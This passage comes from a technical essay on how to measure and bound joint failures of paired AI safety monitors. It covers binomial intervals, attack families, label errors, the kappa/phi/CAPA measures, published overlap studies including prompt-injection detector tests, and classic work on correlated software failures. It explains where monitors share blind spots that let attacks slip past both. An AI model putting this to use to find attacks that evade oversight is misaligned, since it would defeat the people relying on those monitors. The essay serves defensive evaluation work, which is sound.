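The joint miss rate is easier to bound than any of the three measures because it is a simple proportion. But the usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, still fails when there are few joint misses, and its width is zero when there are none. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that such intervals can be too narrow in language-model tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In one of its simulations, with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When failures are rare, the intervals can also be too narrow in a test with thousands of attacks.

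The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead. Its upper limit is the joint miss rate at which a test would have only a 2.5% chance of producing as few joint misses as the tester saw, or fewer. The lower limit works the same way in the other direction. For a test of $n$ attacks with no joint misses, the upper limit $u$ solves

$$(1-u)^n = 0.025$$

The limits for the examples so far are:

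| Joint misses | Observed joint miss rate | 95% Clopper–Pearson interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| 40 of 1,000 (pair X) | 4% | 2.9% to 5.4% |
| 20 of 10,000 (pair Y) | 0.2% | 0.12% to 0.31% |
| 0 of 1,000 | 0% | 0% to 0.37% |

The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, but it is often wider than necessary. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* recommends the somewhat narrower Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for everyday use. For a safety claim, the guaranteed coverage is probably worth the extra width.

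The last row shows how hard it is to demonstrate that good monitors are independent. When each monitor misses 1% of attacks, the independence baseline is 0.01%, and the upper limit of 0.37% is 37 times as high. To show that the joint miss rate is below twice the baseline, a tester would need more than 18,000 attacks with no joint misses. Independent monitors would produce that result only about one time in six.

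The same method can bound B's miss rate on the attacks that A misses. In the pair with miss rates of 2% and 20%, B missed all 20 of A's misses, which gives an exact 95% interval of 83% to 100%. That range is much more useful to a developer than an odds ratio between 11 and infinity.

### Near-duplicate attacks

All these intervals assume that the attacks are independent draws from some larger population, which is rarely true of the attacks in a test set. A red-teamer may find one prompt that works and create 50 versions of it by changing the names, the language or the harmful request. If a monitor misses one version, it will probably miss many of the others.

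Suppose pair X's 1,000 attacks consist of 100 families of 10 versions each, and each monitor catches or misses all 10 versions in a family together. The 40 joint misses are then 4 families, and the test contains only as much information as 100 attacks. The correct interval for the odds ratio runs from 2 to 42, but a program that ignores families will give 5.8 to 15 because its standard error is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2.

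Errors of this size occur in practice. *evalci* (2026), which presents a Python library for comparing language-model test results, cites a finding that standard errors can more than triple once they account for repeated sampling of the same item. It credits the method to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). If the standard error triples, the test provides about a ninth as much information as it appears to.

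A tester can allow for families by resampling them:

1. Draw families at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original test set, keeping every attack in each family drawn.
2. Rebuild the 2×2 table and recalculate the measure.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

To compare two pairs of monitors on the same attacks, the tester should calculate the measure for each pair from every resampled set and look at the difference. This accounts for the effect of the same hard families on both pairs.

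The method needs a reasonable number of families that contain joint misses. If the test set has none, no resampled set will either, and the interval will again have zero width. An exact bound based on families is safer. With no joint misses in 100 families, up to 3.6% of families could get past both monitors, about ten times the 0.37% limit for 1,000 independent attacks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* also found that standard formulas for clustered data fail when there are few data points, so switching to one doesn't solve the problem.

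Large attack families can distort the estimate as well as its interval. If 30 of pair X's 40 joint misses come from one prompt template, removing that template lowers the odds ratio from 9.3 to 2.3 and phi from 0.33 to 0.08. Whether the template should count 30 times or once depends on how common it is among real attacks, which the tester may not know. Recalculating each measure with one family left out at a time would at least show how much the result depends on each family.

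Deciding what counts as a family of attacks takes judgement, because attacks can share a template, an author, a harmful goal or an encoding, and attacks that share one of these may differ in the others. It seems sensible to use the broadest grouping within which monitors could plausibly fail for the same reason, and to report how the interval changes with a narrower grouping.

### Monitor pairs that share a member

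Ten monitors form 45 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent because each monitor belongs to nine of them. One badly trained monitor therefore affects a fifth of the results. A tester who treats the pairs as independent will underestimate the uncertainty of any average across them, however many attacks the test contains.

This matters when testing whether monitors from the same company fail together more often. Suppose two companies built five monitors each. That gives 20 same-company pairs and 25 cross-company pairs, and a standard test would compare the two groups as if each pair were a separate experiment. A better test keeps the monitors' records as they are and shuffles the company labels. There are only 126 ways to split ten monitors into two groups of five. The tester calculates the gap between same-group and cross-group pairs for every split and counts how many gaps are at least as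 large as the real one. Even if the real split has the largest gap, the p-value is 1 in 126, which is respectable evidence but far weaker than a test that treats the 45 pairs as independent might suggest.

To put an interval around an average, the tester can resample monitors the same way as families and use all the pairs in each drawn set. If a monitor is drawn twice, the tester has to leave out its pair with itself, because the phi for that pair would be 1. Resampling families and monitors together covers both sources of uncertainty.

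Resampling monitors makes sense only if the tester wants to draw conclusions about monitors beyond those in the test. A developer choosing among ten particular monitors needs to resample only the attacks. Someone who claims that probes in general fail differently from judges is drawing conclusions about untested monitors. Three probes and three judges are too few to support a strong general claim, and resampling them gives only a rough idea of the uncertainty.

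### Harmless items labelled as attacks

Labelling errors especially distort measures of joint failure. If someone mislabels a harmless request as an attack, every good monitor will pass it, and the record will show a joint miss. The more accurate the monitors are on harmless requests, the more often these errors count as joint misses.

In pair Y, 20 wrong labels among 10,000 would be enough to account for all 20 joint misses. Removing those items would leave cells of 0, 80, 80 and 9,820. The odds ratio would fall from 31 to 0, and the apparent dependence would disappear. In pair X, the same error rate of 1 in 500 would produce two false joint misses and raise the odds ratio only from 8.9 to 9.3.

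Wrong labels can make independent monitors look strongly dependent. If two monitors independently miss 1% of real attacks, and 1% of the test set is harmless items mislabeled as attacks that both monitors pass, each monitor's recorded miss rate will be about 2% and their joint miss rate about 1%. Phi will be 0.50 and the odds ratio about 100.

Such items affect the table exactly as the all-or-nothing blind spot did in the earlier example, where a fixed share of attacks was certain to beat both monitors. We can't distinguish the two from catches and misses alone, so someone has to read the items. This takes little work when misses are rare, because there are few joint misses. Reviewers should see the joint misses mixed with other items and without the monitors' results, since knowing that two monitors passed an item could make them more likely to call it harmless.

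Reviewers need to check single misses as well as joint ones, because a harmless item mislabelled as an attack is recorded as a single miss if one monitor flagged it and the other passed it. Attacks mislabelled as harmless are harder to find. They never enter the count, although they may be just the kind of attack that also looks harmless to monitors. The record may therefore lack some real joint misses, and checking only the items already labelled as attacks can remove false joint misses but can't recover the real ones.

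## Do published measures of language-model error overlap fit catch-or-miss data?

Researchers have compared the mistakes of hundreds of language models, and their results might help a developer learn which models fail together before building a large set of attacks. Most of this work used multiple-choice questions, which have several possible wrong answers. Some of the published measures are meaningless for catch-or-miss data, because a monitor can be wrong about an attack only by passing it.

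### The same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, mostly using answers from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and calculated how often the two had chosen the same wrong option:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Same under random guessing |
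|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

On a question with $k$ options, two random guesses among the wrong ones agree with probability $1/(k-1)$. This is one third on Helm, where each question has three wrong options, and less on Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options. Catch-or-miss data has only two options, so the probability is 1. Two monitors that miss the same attack have both passed it, so they always agree. In the running example, they agree on all 40 joint misses. If their misses were independent, there would be 10 joint misses, and they would agree on all 10.

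Kim and colleagues' 60% is how often two models chose the same answer on questions that both got wrong. It does not mean that a second monitor misses 60% of the attacks that get past the first, because that rate would be calculated from all of the first monitor's misses. One pair of models on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Those questions made up about 22% of the total, and this joint error rate is the useful number for a pair of monitors.

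Models can often choose the same wrong answer and still rarely all fail on the same question. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, yet at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Agreement on wrong answers does no harm to a set of monitors when one flag is enough to catch an attack, but it hurts a majority vote, which was 84.3% accurate in this study, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

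Kim and colleagues' findings on the causes of agreement call for the same caution, because they concern which wrong option the models chose. On Hugging Face, two models agreed on wrong answers more often if they came from the same company (by 6.6 percentage points) or had the same architecture (by 7.6 points). More accurate models also agreed more. But two accurate models may share very few errors and still choose the same option on those few, perhaps because they err only on questions with a tempting wrong option.

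A third dataset in the study is closer to monitoring. Twenty models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. The researchers treated the difference between a model's rating and a human's as the model's error, and correlated these errors between models. The correlation was about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. If a developer turned such ratings into yes-or-no verdicts, phi would be the corresponding measure. However, both models' errors are measured against the same human rating, so an odd human rating makes the models look as if they erred together. The researchers call these ratings subjective.

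### Error consistency is kappa

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). It extends error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues proposed in 2020 to compare the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people.

Error consistency starts from the share of items on which two classifiers are both right or both wrong, and compares it with the share expected if their errors were independent. For two monitors tested on attacks, these shares are

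$$c_{\text{obs}} = p_{AB} + (1-p_A-p_B+p_{AB}), \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = p_A\,p_B + (1-p_A)(1-p_B)$$

and error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

This is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, applied to whether each classifier was right. In the running example, the monitors both miss 40 attacks and both catch 840, so $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.88. If their misses were independent, the expected value would be 0.82, so kappa is 0.06 / 0.18 = 0.33.

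Phi is also 0.33 for this pair, and the match is no accident. Substituting the two shares into the formula gives

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{AB} - p_A\,p_B}{\tfrac12\,[\,p_A(1-p_B) + p_B(1-p_A)\,]}$$

Kappa and phi have the same numerator. Kappa divides it by the ordinary average of $p_A(1-p_B)$ and $p_B(1-p_A)$, while phi divides it by their geometric mean. The two means are equal when the miss rates are equal, and otherwise the ordinary average is larger. So kappa equals phi when the miss rates are equal and is otherwise closer to zero, unless both measures are zero.

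Unequal miss rates therefore limit kappa even more than phi. For a monitor that misses 2% of attacks, the largest possible values are:

| Other monitor's miss rate | Largest phi | Largest kappa |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| 20% | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.04 |

Dividing kappa by its maximum gives the same normalised phi as before.

Goel and colleagues describe error consistency as adjusting for accuracy. The adjustment makes independent classifiers score zero whatever their accuracy, but values above zero still depend on miss rates. Kappa is 0.33 for pair X and 0.19 for pair Y, exactly like phi, although the two pairs' tetrachoric correlations are nearly equal.

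A tester also has to check which kappa a study reports. Many studies apply Cohen's kappa to the monitors' verdicts, whereas error consistency applies it to whether those verdicts were right. The two are equal on attacks alone, where flagging is always right, but can differ widely when the data include harmless items. Suppose two monitors see 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless items, each independently misses 10% of the attacks, and neither flags anything harmless. Kappa on their verdicts is 0.82, only because both are good at telling attacks from harmless items. Error consistency is 0.05 on the full set and 0 on the attacks.

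### How precise is a kappa?

According to *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (NeurIPS 2025), researchers used to report error consistency without confidence intervals. The paper describes how to calculate these intervals by resampling the data. In well-known comparisons of people and image classifiers, the method confirmed the general difference between people and machines, but many reported differences between classifiers were not statistically significant.

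Kappa estimates for monitors are subject to the same noise. For pair X, with 1,000 attacks, the 95% interval for kappa is about 0.24 to 0.43. With 100 attacks in the same proportions, it would be about 0.03 to 0.63, which is too wide to rank monitor pairs reliably.

The paper also relates error consistency to the probability that one classifier copies the other's responses, and uses this model to advise on how many trials an experiment needs. A simple version works well for monitors with equal miss rates. Suppose B copies A's verdict on a third of attacks, chosen at random, and misses 10% of the others independently. Both then miss

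$$\tfrac13 \times 10\% + \tfrac23 \times 1\% = 4\%$$

of attacks, as in the running example. Kappa is simply the share copied. The same share gives the earlier pair in which each monitor misses half of all attacks and both miss a third, which is why that pair also has a kappa of 0.33. No monitor really copies another in this way, but the model gives the number a concrete meaning that "a kappa of 0.33" lacks.

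### CAPA with two verdicts

Goel and colleagues changed error consistency in two ways. They wanted different wrong answers to count as disagreement, and they wanted to use the probability that a model gives to each option instead of only its final choice. CAPA therefore replaces the observed agreement with the chance that two models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. If $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the probabilities that the models give to option $o$, this is

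$$c^p_{\text{obs}} = \text{average over questions of } \sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

For the agreement expected by chance, let $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. Two independent models agree on the correct answer with probability $\bar p_1 \bar p_2$. They are both wrong with probability $(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)$, and CAPA assumes that each then picks among the $k-1$ wrong options evenly:

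$$c^p_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1\,\bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2) \times \text{average of } \frac{1}{k-1}$$

CAPA then combines the two quantities in the same way as kappa.

An example with 1,000 four-option questions shows the effect of the first change. As in the running example, each model gets 100 wrong, including 40 that both get wrong. We use only the models' final choices. Error consistency is 0.33 whichever wrong options the models choose. CAPA is 0.36 if they choose the same wrong option on all 40 questions, 0.27 if they do so on 24, and 0.14 if they never do.

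Both changes have no effect when there are two verdicts and no probabilities. We give probability 1 to the verdict that a monitor chose and 0 to the other. The sum in $c^p_{\text{obs}}$ is then 1 when the verdicts match and 0 when they differ, and with only two verdicts they match exactly when both monitors are right or both are wrong. The average probability of the correct verdict is the monitor's catch rate, and $1/(k-1)$ is 1. Observed and expected agreement are therefore the same as in error consistency, so CAPA reduces to kappa, as Goel and colleagues state in their appendix.

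"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight", which introduced CAPA, rejects phi because it ignores probabilities and doesn't distinguish between different wrong answers. Neither reason applies to catch-or-miss records, which contain no probabilities and only one kind of wrong answer, so a tester has no reason to prefer CAPA to phi for these records.

CAPA can be calculated from judges' probabilities, but this is risky. Suppose a judge assigns "attack" a probability of 0.9 on 90% of attacks and 0.3 on the rest, and flags anything above 0.5. An exact copy of this judge would miss the same attacks, so kappa would be 1. CAPA would be only 0.24, because it is calculated as if each judge drew its verdicts at random using those probabilities, and even identical judges would then often disagree. A developer who applies a fixed threshold should use the verdicts instead of the probabilities.

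### Joint failure and answer agreement

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, separate two things that CAPA combines. They ran 38 models five times on each question from ten families of benchmarks, and compared every run of one model with every run of the other. Their measure of shared wrong answers is the product of two probabilities:

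- **Joint failure**, $J$, is how likely both models are to err on a question when at least one of them does.
- **Answer agreement**, $E$, is how likely their answers are to match when both err.

$E$ is the type of figure Kim and colleagues reported, and it is always 1 for monitors. The remaining measure, $J$, is easy to calculate from a 2×2 table. In the running example, of the 160 attacks that at least one monitor misses, both miss 40, so $J$ is 25%.

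Tieman and Markou correct for chance with a baseline that also has two parts. The first part is the value of $J$ expected under independence:

$$J_{\text{exp}} = \frac{p_A\,p_B}{p_A + p_B - p_A\,p_B}$$

The second comes from the other 36 models. For each question, the researchers calculate how often two wrong answers drawn from those models match, then average this over questions. Some wrong options are much more tempting than others, so different models' wrong answers matched up to 3.2 times as often as expected under CAPA's assumption of evenly spread guesses. CAPA therefore gives higher values than this measure for the same pairs.

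With only two possible verdicts, any two wrong answers are the same, so the second part is always 1 and the other models drop out of the baseline. The baseline is then plain independence, which assumes that a monitor is equally likely to miss every attack. Tieman and Markou note that differences in difficulty between questions therefore stay in $J$.

For the running example, $J_{\text{exp}}$ is 5.3%, and correcting 25% for chance in the same way as kappa gives 0.21. This turns out to be another version of kappa:

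$$\frac{J - J_{\text{exp}}}{1 - J_{\text{exp}}} = \kappa \times \frac{\text{average miss rate}}{\text{share of attacks that at least one monitor misses}}$$

Here that is 0.33 × 10/16. The extra factor does not correct for unequal miss rates. If A misses 2% of attacks and B misses 20%, including all those that A misses, the corrected value is 0.08, which is even lower than kappa.

The study's best-known result, −0.216, is an average correlation between error overlap and another measure, not a measure of overlap itself. The researchers collected the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' answers compressed together than apart, after allowing for length and the frequency of each character code. They call the resulting distance generative-process diversity. Pairs of models that were farther apart tended to share fewer wrong answers on the benchmarks.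 The researchers used rank correlations and held fixed the models' accuracy and the similarity in meaning of their answers. The correlation was negative in all ten benchmark families, and the 95% interval for the average runs from −0.309 to −0.122.

Only the correlation with joint failure could apply to monitors. It was −0.200, compared with −0.141 for answer agreement. It weakened to −0.152 and −0.101 when the researchers measured similarity in meaning with two stronger models, and the interval for the second included zero. A correlation of −0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation in ranks, so compression distance might help to shortlist monitors but can't replace testing them on the same attacks.

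### Joint misses in tests of real monitors

A few recent studies tested monitors or similar classifiers on the same items and published enough to calculate joint misses. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) tested a safety judge called Jev on 267 harmful responses. Jev could delegate uncertain cases, so the study counted only its 30 confident misses. WildGuard, a widely used guard classifier, also missed 16 of these. With its threshold set to delegate equally often, WildGuard confidently missed 12.4% of the harmful responses, or 33. If the 16 are among those 33, the overlap is more than four times what independence predicts. The overlap also depends heavily on the threshold. When the study required a confidence of 0.99, Jev's confident misses fell to 1.9%, or about five responses, so there could be at most five joint misses.

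Shin (2026), in *Exposure is not manifestation*, compared a frontier judge with a small auditor, a 146-million-parameter model whose internal representation feeds a simple classifier. Both had to detect behaviour such as flattery and invented memories in 720 replies from language models. Both were right on 484 replies, only the auditor on 39, only the judge on 170, and neither on 27. Shin reports a phi of 0.097 and an odds ratio of 1.97 for this table, which counts both misses and false alarms as errors.

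Other figures in the paper make it possible to separate them. The judge missed 64 of the 225 replies that showed the behaviour, and the auditor caught 37 of those 64. Both missed the remaining 27, so every joint error was a miss. Both flagged 114 (50.7%), so the auditor alone missed 47. On these 225 replies, phi is 0.12 and the odds ratio is 1.8, with a 95% interval from just under 1 to 3.2.

The table below puts these two pairs next to the two from Yang's study, counting reviews as catches:

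| Pair | Items to flag | Misses of each | Both miss | Expected if independent | Phi |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Jev and WildGuard | 267 | 30 and 33 | 16 | 3.7 | 0.44 |
| Yang's two judges | 560 | 59 and 59 | 29 | 6.2 | 0.43 |
| Shin's auditor and judge | 225 | 74 and 64 | 27 | 21 | 0.12 |
| Yang's rule list and judge | 560 | 75 and 59 | 7 | 7.9 | −0.02 |

Pairs of more similar monitors have a much higher phi than pairs of monitors that work in different ways. This fits the usual advice to combine different kinds of monitor, but four pairs from three studies are weak evidence for a general rule. The labels in Shin's study also came from another frontier model, so some of the judge's apparent misses may be labelling errors. The auditor's independence came with a drawback, since flagging a reply whenever either monitor flagged it raised the false-alarm rate from 0.4% to 25.3%.

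In *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026), three small language models judged 300 false claims with altered numbers and 300 with altered names. The paper counts only accepted false claims as errors, which is the right calculation for monitors. Phi averaged 0.40 for altered numbers and 0.37 for altered names. Larger panels had an average phi of 0.39 in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) and 0.21 in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), but these figures cover errors of every kind.

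Published miss rates can sometimes limit the possible overlap even when a study doesn't report joint misses. *Send a SCOUT First* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten detectors on the same 255 prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in content that an AI system reads. GPT-4o, used as a judge, missed 30 of them, and a classifier built on the DeBERTa model missed 59. Those totals allow up to 30 joint misses, but the paper also reports miss rates by type of attack. GPT-4o missed 9 of the 42 attacks in the "tool" category, while the classifier missed none. Adding up the largest possible overlap in each category gives at most 21 joint misses. If the two detectors' misses were independent, we would expect about 7, so the dependence could still be anything from negative to strongly positive. The classifier caught at least 9 of the 30 attacks that GPT-4o missed, though it also flagged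 a third of harmless items.

Some published coefficients can be mistaken for measures of joint misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed scored seven safeguards on the same 800 prompts and found phis from 0.016 to 1.000. They recorded a breach only when a prompt got past the safeguard and the protected model gave a harmful answer. Two safeguards, a filter and a probe, blocked none of the prompts, so their breach records matched perfectly because both showed how the unprotected model responded. As monitors, both missed every attack, so phi for their misses is undefined. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend also scoring the model with no safeguard, which exposes this problem.

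### How far question-answering results carry over

Results from question-answering apply most directly to judges that check a model's answers. Kim and colleagues scored models against a judge's own answers and found that the judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models and found that judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). Both studies concern overlap between a judge and the model it watches, which is a reason not to choose a judge that closely resembles that model, but whether two judges miss the same attacks is a separate question.

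The published averages are of little use for that question, but the leaderboard data behind them could be more helpful. Anyone can mark each model's answers right or wrong, build a 2×2 table for a pair of models, and calculate their joint error rate, phi or odds ratio. These errors still differ from a monitor's misses in important ways. Nobody wrote the questions to get past a particular model, whereas an attacker may look for weaknesses that two monitors share. Models often fail a question because they lack some knowledge, while a monitor may recognise an attack as suspicious and still pass it because the developer set a high threshold for flagging. Models also make many more errors on test questions than a good monitor makes on attacks, and phi and kappa both change with the error rate. The false claims that Gorbett and colleagues used come closer, since accepting one is effectively a miss,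 but nobody designed those claims to deceive.

Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and warn that AI oversight could suffer from common blind spots. Monitors built on those models may well make more similar mistakes too, but CAPA also depends on which wrong answers the models choose, and only joint failure matters for monitors. A direct test would measure how often each pair of models fails together on ordinary questions, then run the same models as monitors on a set of attacks and see whether the pairs rank similarly. Until someone does this, a developer can reasonably use question-answering results to decide which pairs to test first, but not to estimate how many attacks will get past both.

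## How much joint failure comes from some attacks being harder than others?

Two monitors with nothing in common will still miss many of the same attacks if some attacks are harder than others. Suppose a tester has 5,000 attacks, and monitors A and B each miss 2% of the easier half and 38% of the harder half. Within each half their misses are independent. The expected counts are:

| | Both miss | Only A misses | Only B misses | Both catch | Odds ratio |
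|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Easier half | 1 | 49 | 49 | 2,401 | 1 |
| Harder half | 361 | 589 | 589 | 961 | 1 |
| All attacks | 362 | 638 | 638 | 3,362 | 3.0 |

Each monitor misses 20% of all attacks, so if their misses were independent, both would miss the same attack 4% of the time. They actually do so 7.2% of the time. Phi is 0.20, the pooled odds ratio is 3.0 and the tetrachoric correlation is 0.36. All three measures show dependence, even though the monitors' misses are independent within each half of the attacks.

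The dependence appears because 950 of the 1,000 attacks that A misses come from the harder half. A miss by A is therefore a sign that the attack is hard, and B misses 36% of those attacks, compared with 16% of the attacks that A catches. (Non-collapsibility, which made a pooled odds ratio too low in an earlier example, has the opposite effect.)

### Joint misses and the variance of difficulty

Reliability engineers studied this problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions and taking a majority vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out how often such programs would fail together if the teams worked independently. For each input $x$, they defined $\theta(x)$ as the share of all the programs people might write for the task that would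 fail on $x$. For monitors, $x$ is an attack, and $\theta(x)$ is the probability that a monitor drawn at random from some large population misses it.

If we draw two monitors independently, both miss attack $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. The joint miss rate is the average of this over all attacks, $E[\theta^2]$. Each monitor's expected miss rate is $E[\theta]$, so the independence baseline is $(E[\theta])^2$. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, which gives

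$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

The joint miss rate exceeds the baseline by the variance of difficulty. In the example, every attack's difficulty is 0.18 above or below the average of 0.20, so the variance is 0.18², or 3.24%. Adding this to the baseline of 4% gives a joint miss rate of 7.24%.

A variance can't be negative, so on average, monitors drawn this way miss the same attacks at least as often as they would if their misses were independent. The two rates are equal only if every attack is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

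They also warned against treating a low failure rate as a sign of independence. In one of their hypothetical cases, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. The average program fails on only 2 inputs in 10,000. Yet their figures imply that two programs would fail together about 145 times as often as independence predicts, even though phi would be only 0.03. A majority vote of five programs would cut the failure rate about 100-fold, whereas independence would predict a cut of more than 100,000-fold.

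Dividing the variance by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the average miss rate, gives phi:

$$\phi = \frac{\text{Var}(\theta)}{p(1-p)}$$

The denominator is the largest variance possible at that miss rate, which occurs when every attack is either certain to succeed or certain to fail. Differences in difficulty can therefore produce any phi from 0 to 1. The running example's phi of 0.33 could come from two unrelated monitors if one attack in 13 had a 70% chance of getting past each monitor and the rest had a 5% chance.

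This formula describes the average pair, and a particular pair can differ from it. Eckhardt and Lee note that two programs may by chance fail on completely separate inputs, even if all inputs are equally hard for programs in general.

A judge whose answers vary from run to run has a probability of missing each attack, so the formula also applies to running the same judge twice. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) proves the equivalent result for methods of finding faults in a program. If an engineer applies the same method twice, the chance that both attempts miss a fault is at least as high as independence predicts, because the second attempt is most likely to fail on the faults that the first one missed.

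### When different monitors find different attacks hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods. In terms of monitors, attack $x$ now has two difficulties, $\theta_A(x)$ for monitors of A's kind and $\theta_B(x)$ for monitors of B's kind. One monitor of each kind will both miss the attack with probability $\theta_A(x)\,\theta_B(x)$. Averaging over attacks gives

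$$E[\theta_A\theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \text{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

The covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if attacks that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. Suppose A still misses 2% of one half of the attacks and 38% of the other, while B's miss rate is always 20% overall:

| B's miss rate where A misses 2% | B's miss rate where A misses 38% | Joint miss rate | Phi |
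|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 38% | 7.2% | 0.20 |
| 20% | 20% | 4.0% | 0 |
| 38% | 2% | 0.8% | −0.20 |

If all attacks are equally hard for one monitor, the two monitors' misses are independent, however much difficulty varies for the other. The middle row is an example. *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2004) credits this result to Littlewood and Miller.

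A mixed pair also can't have a higher joint miss rate than the average of the two unmixed pairs, because $\theta_A\theta_B \le \tfrac12(\theta_A^2+\theta_B^2)$ for every attack. But it can have a higher rate than the better unmixed pair. If A's kind of monitor is much more accurate than B's, two of A's kind may let fewer attacks through than one of each.

Negative covariance is possible, but a developer shouldn't count on it. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation between difficulties in one set of experimental programs and a negative one in another, which the review describes as rather contrived. According to the review, there seems to be no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. Estimating the correlation takes many programs of each kind, which is impractical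 when each program needs a team of programmers. It is presumably easier for probes, since a developer can train many of them on different samples of data with little compute.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986. They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students wrote their programs in Pascal without communicating with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 output bits differed from a reference program's.

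At least two programs failed together on each of 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 that independence would predict. This was strong evidence against independence. But the prediction assumes that all inputs are equally hard, so either uneven difficulty or mistakes shared by particular programs could explain the excess. The same team later traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometric calculations.

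Littlewood and colleagues report that majority votes of three programs were still about ten times as reliable as single programs on average, though some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

### Programs written by language models

Language models have made it easy to produce many versions of a program, and at least three studies in 2026 tested whether those versions fail independently. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with the original specification in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used 23 models in five coding tools and asked each model to write the program in each of Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

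The excess was larger within each language. The 13 Pascal programs had 419 joint failures, compared with the 2.7 expected if they failed independently. Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

Ron and colleagues also calculated phi for each pair of programs. Only 21 programs ever failed, so phi is defined for 210 pairs. It was exactly 1 for 121 of them, which is possible only if 16 programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

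Uneven difficulty alone would not produce this pattern. Sixteen of the 48 programs failed on those inputs. If every program had independently had a one-in-three chance of failing on each input, phi would have been close to one third for every pair, but it was 1 for 121 pairs and zero or negative for 56. The 16 programs shared a weakness that the others lacked. This difference doesn't show up in the Eckhardt–Lee formula, which gives only the average over all pairs.

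In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs that 12 models wrote in five programming languages for 224 contest problems. For each pair of imperfect programs, they compared the number of tests both failed with the number expected if each program's failures fell at random among the tests. The difference, expressed as a z-score, averaged 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size.

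Nogueira and colleagues concluded that failures overlap more on edge cases, but their average z-scores for edge cases and ordinary tests aren't directly comparable. With $n$ tests, the z-score equals $\phi\sqrt{n-1}$, so it rises with the number of tests even if $\phi$ stays the same. Each problem had 10 ordinary tests and an average of about 21 edge cases. That difference alone would raise a z-score of 2.04 to about 3.0, so most of the apparent increase may come from having more tests.

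Their other results show more clearly that the failures were dependent. Majority votes of three programs achieved only 43% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, and only 27% when all three came from the same model. The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs and found one fault, which made programs too slow, in 254 of them. Four models wrote 209 of those 254, which suggests that the fault reflects a weakness in those models as well as a hard problem.

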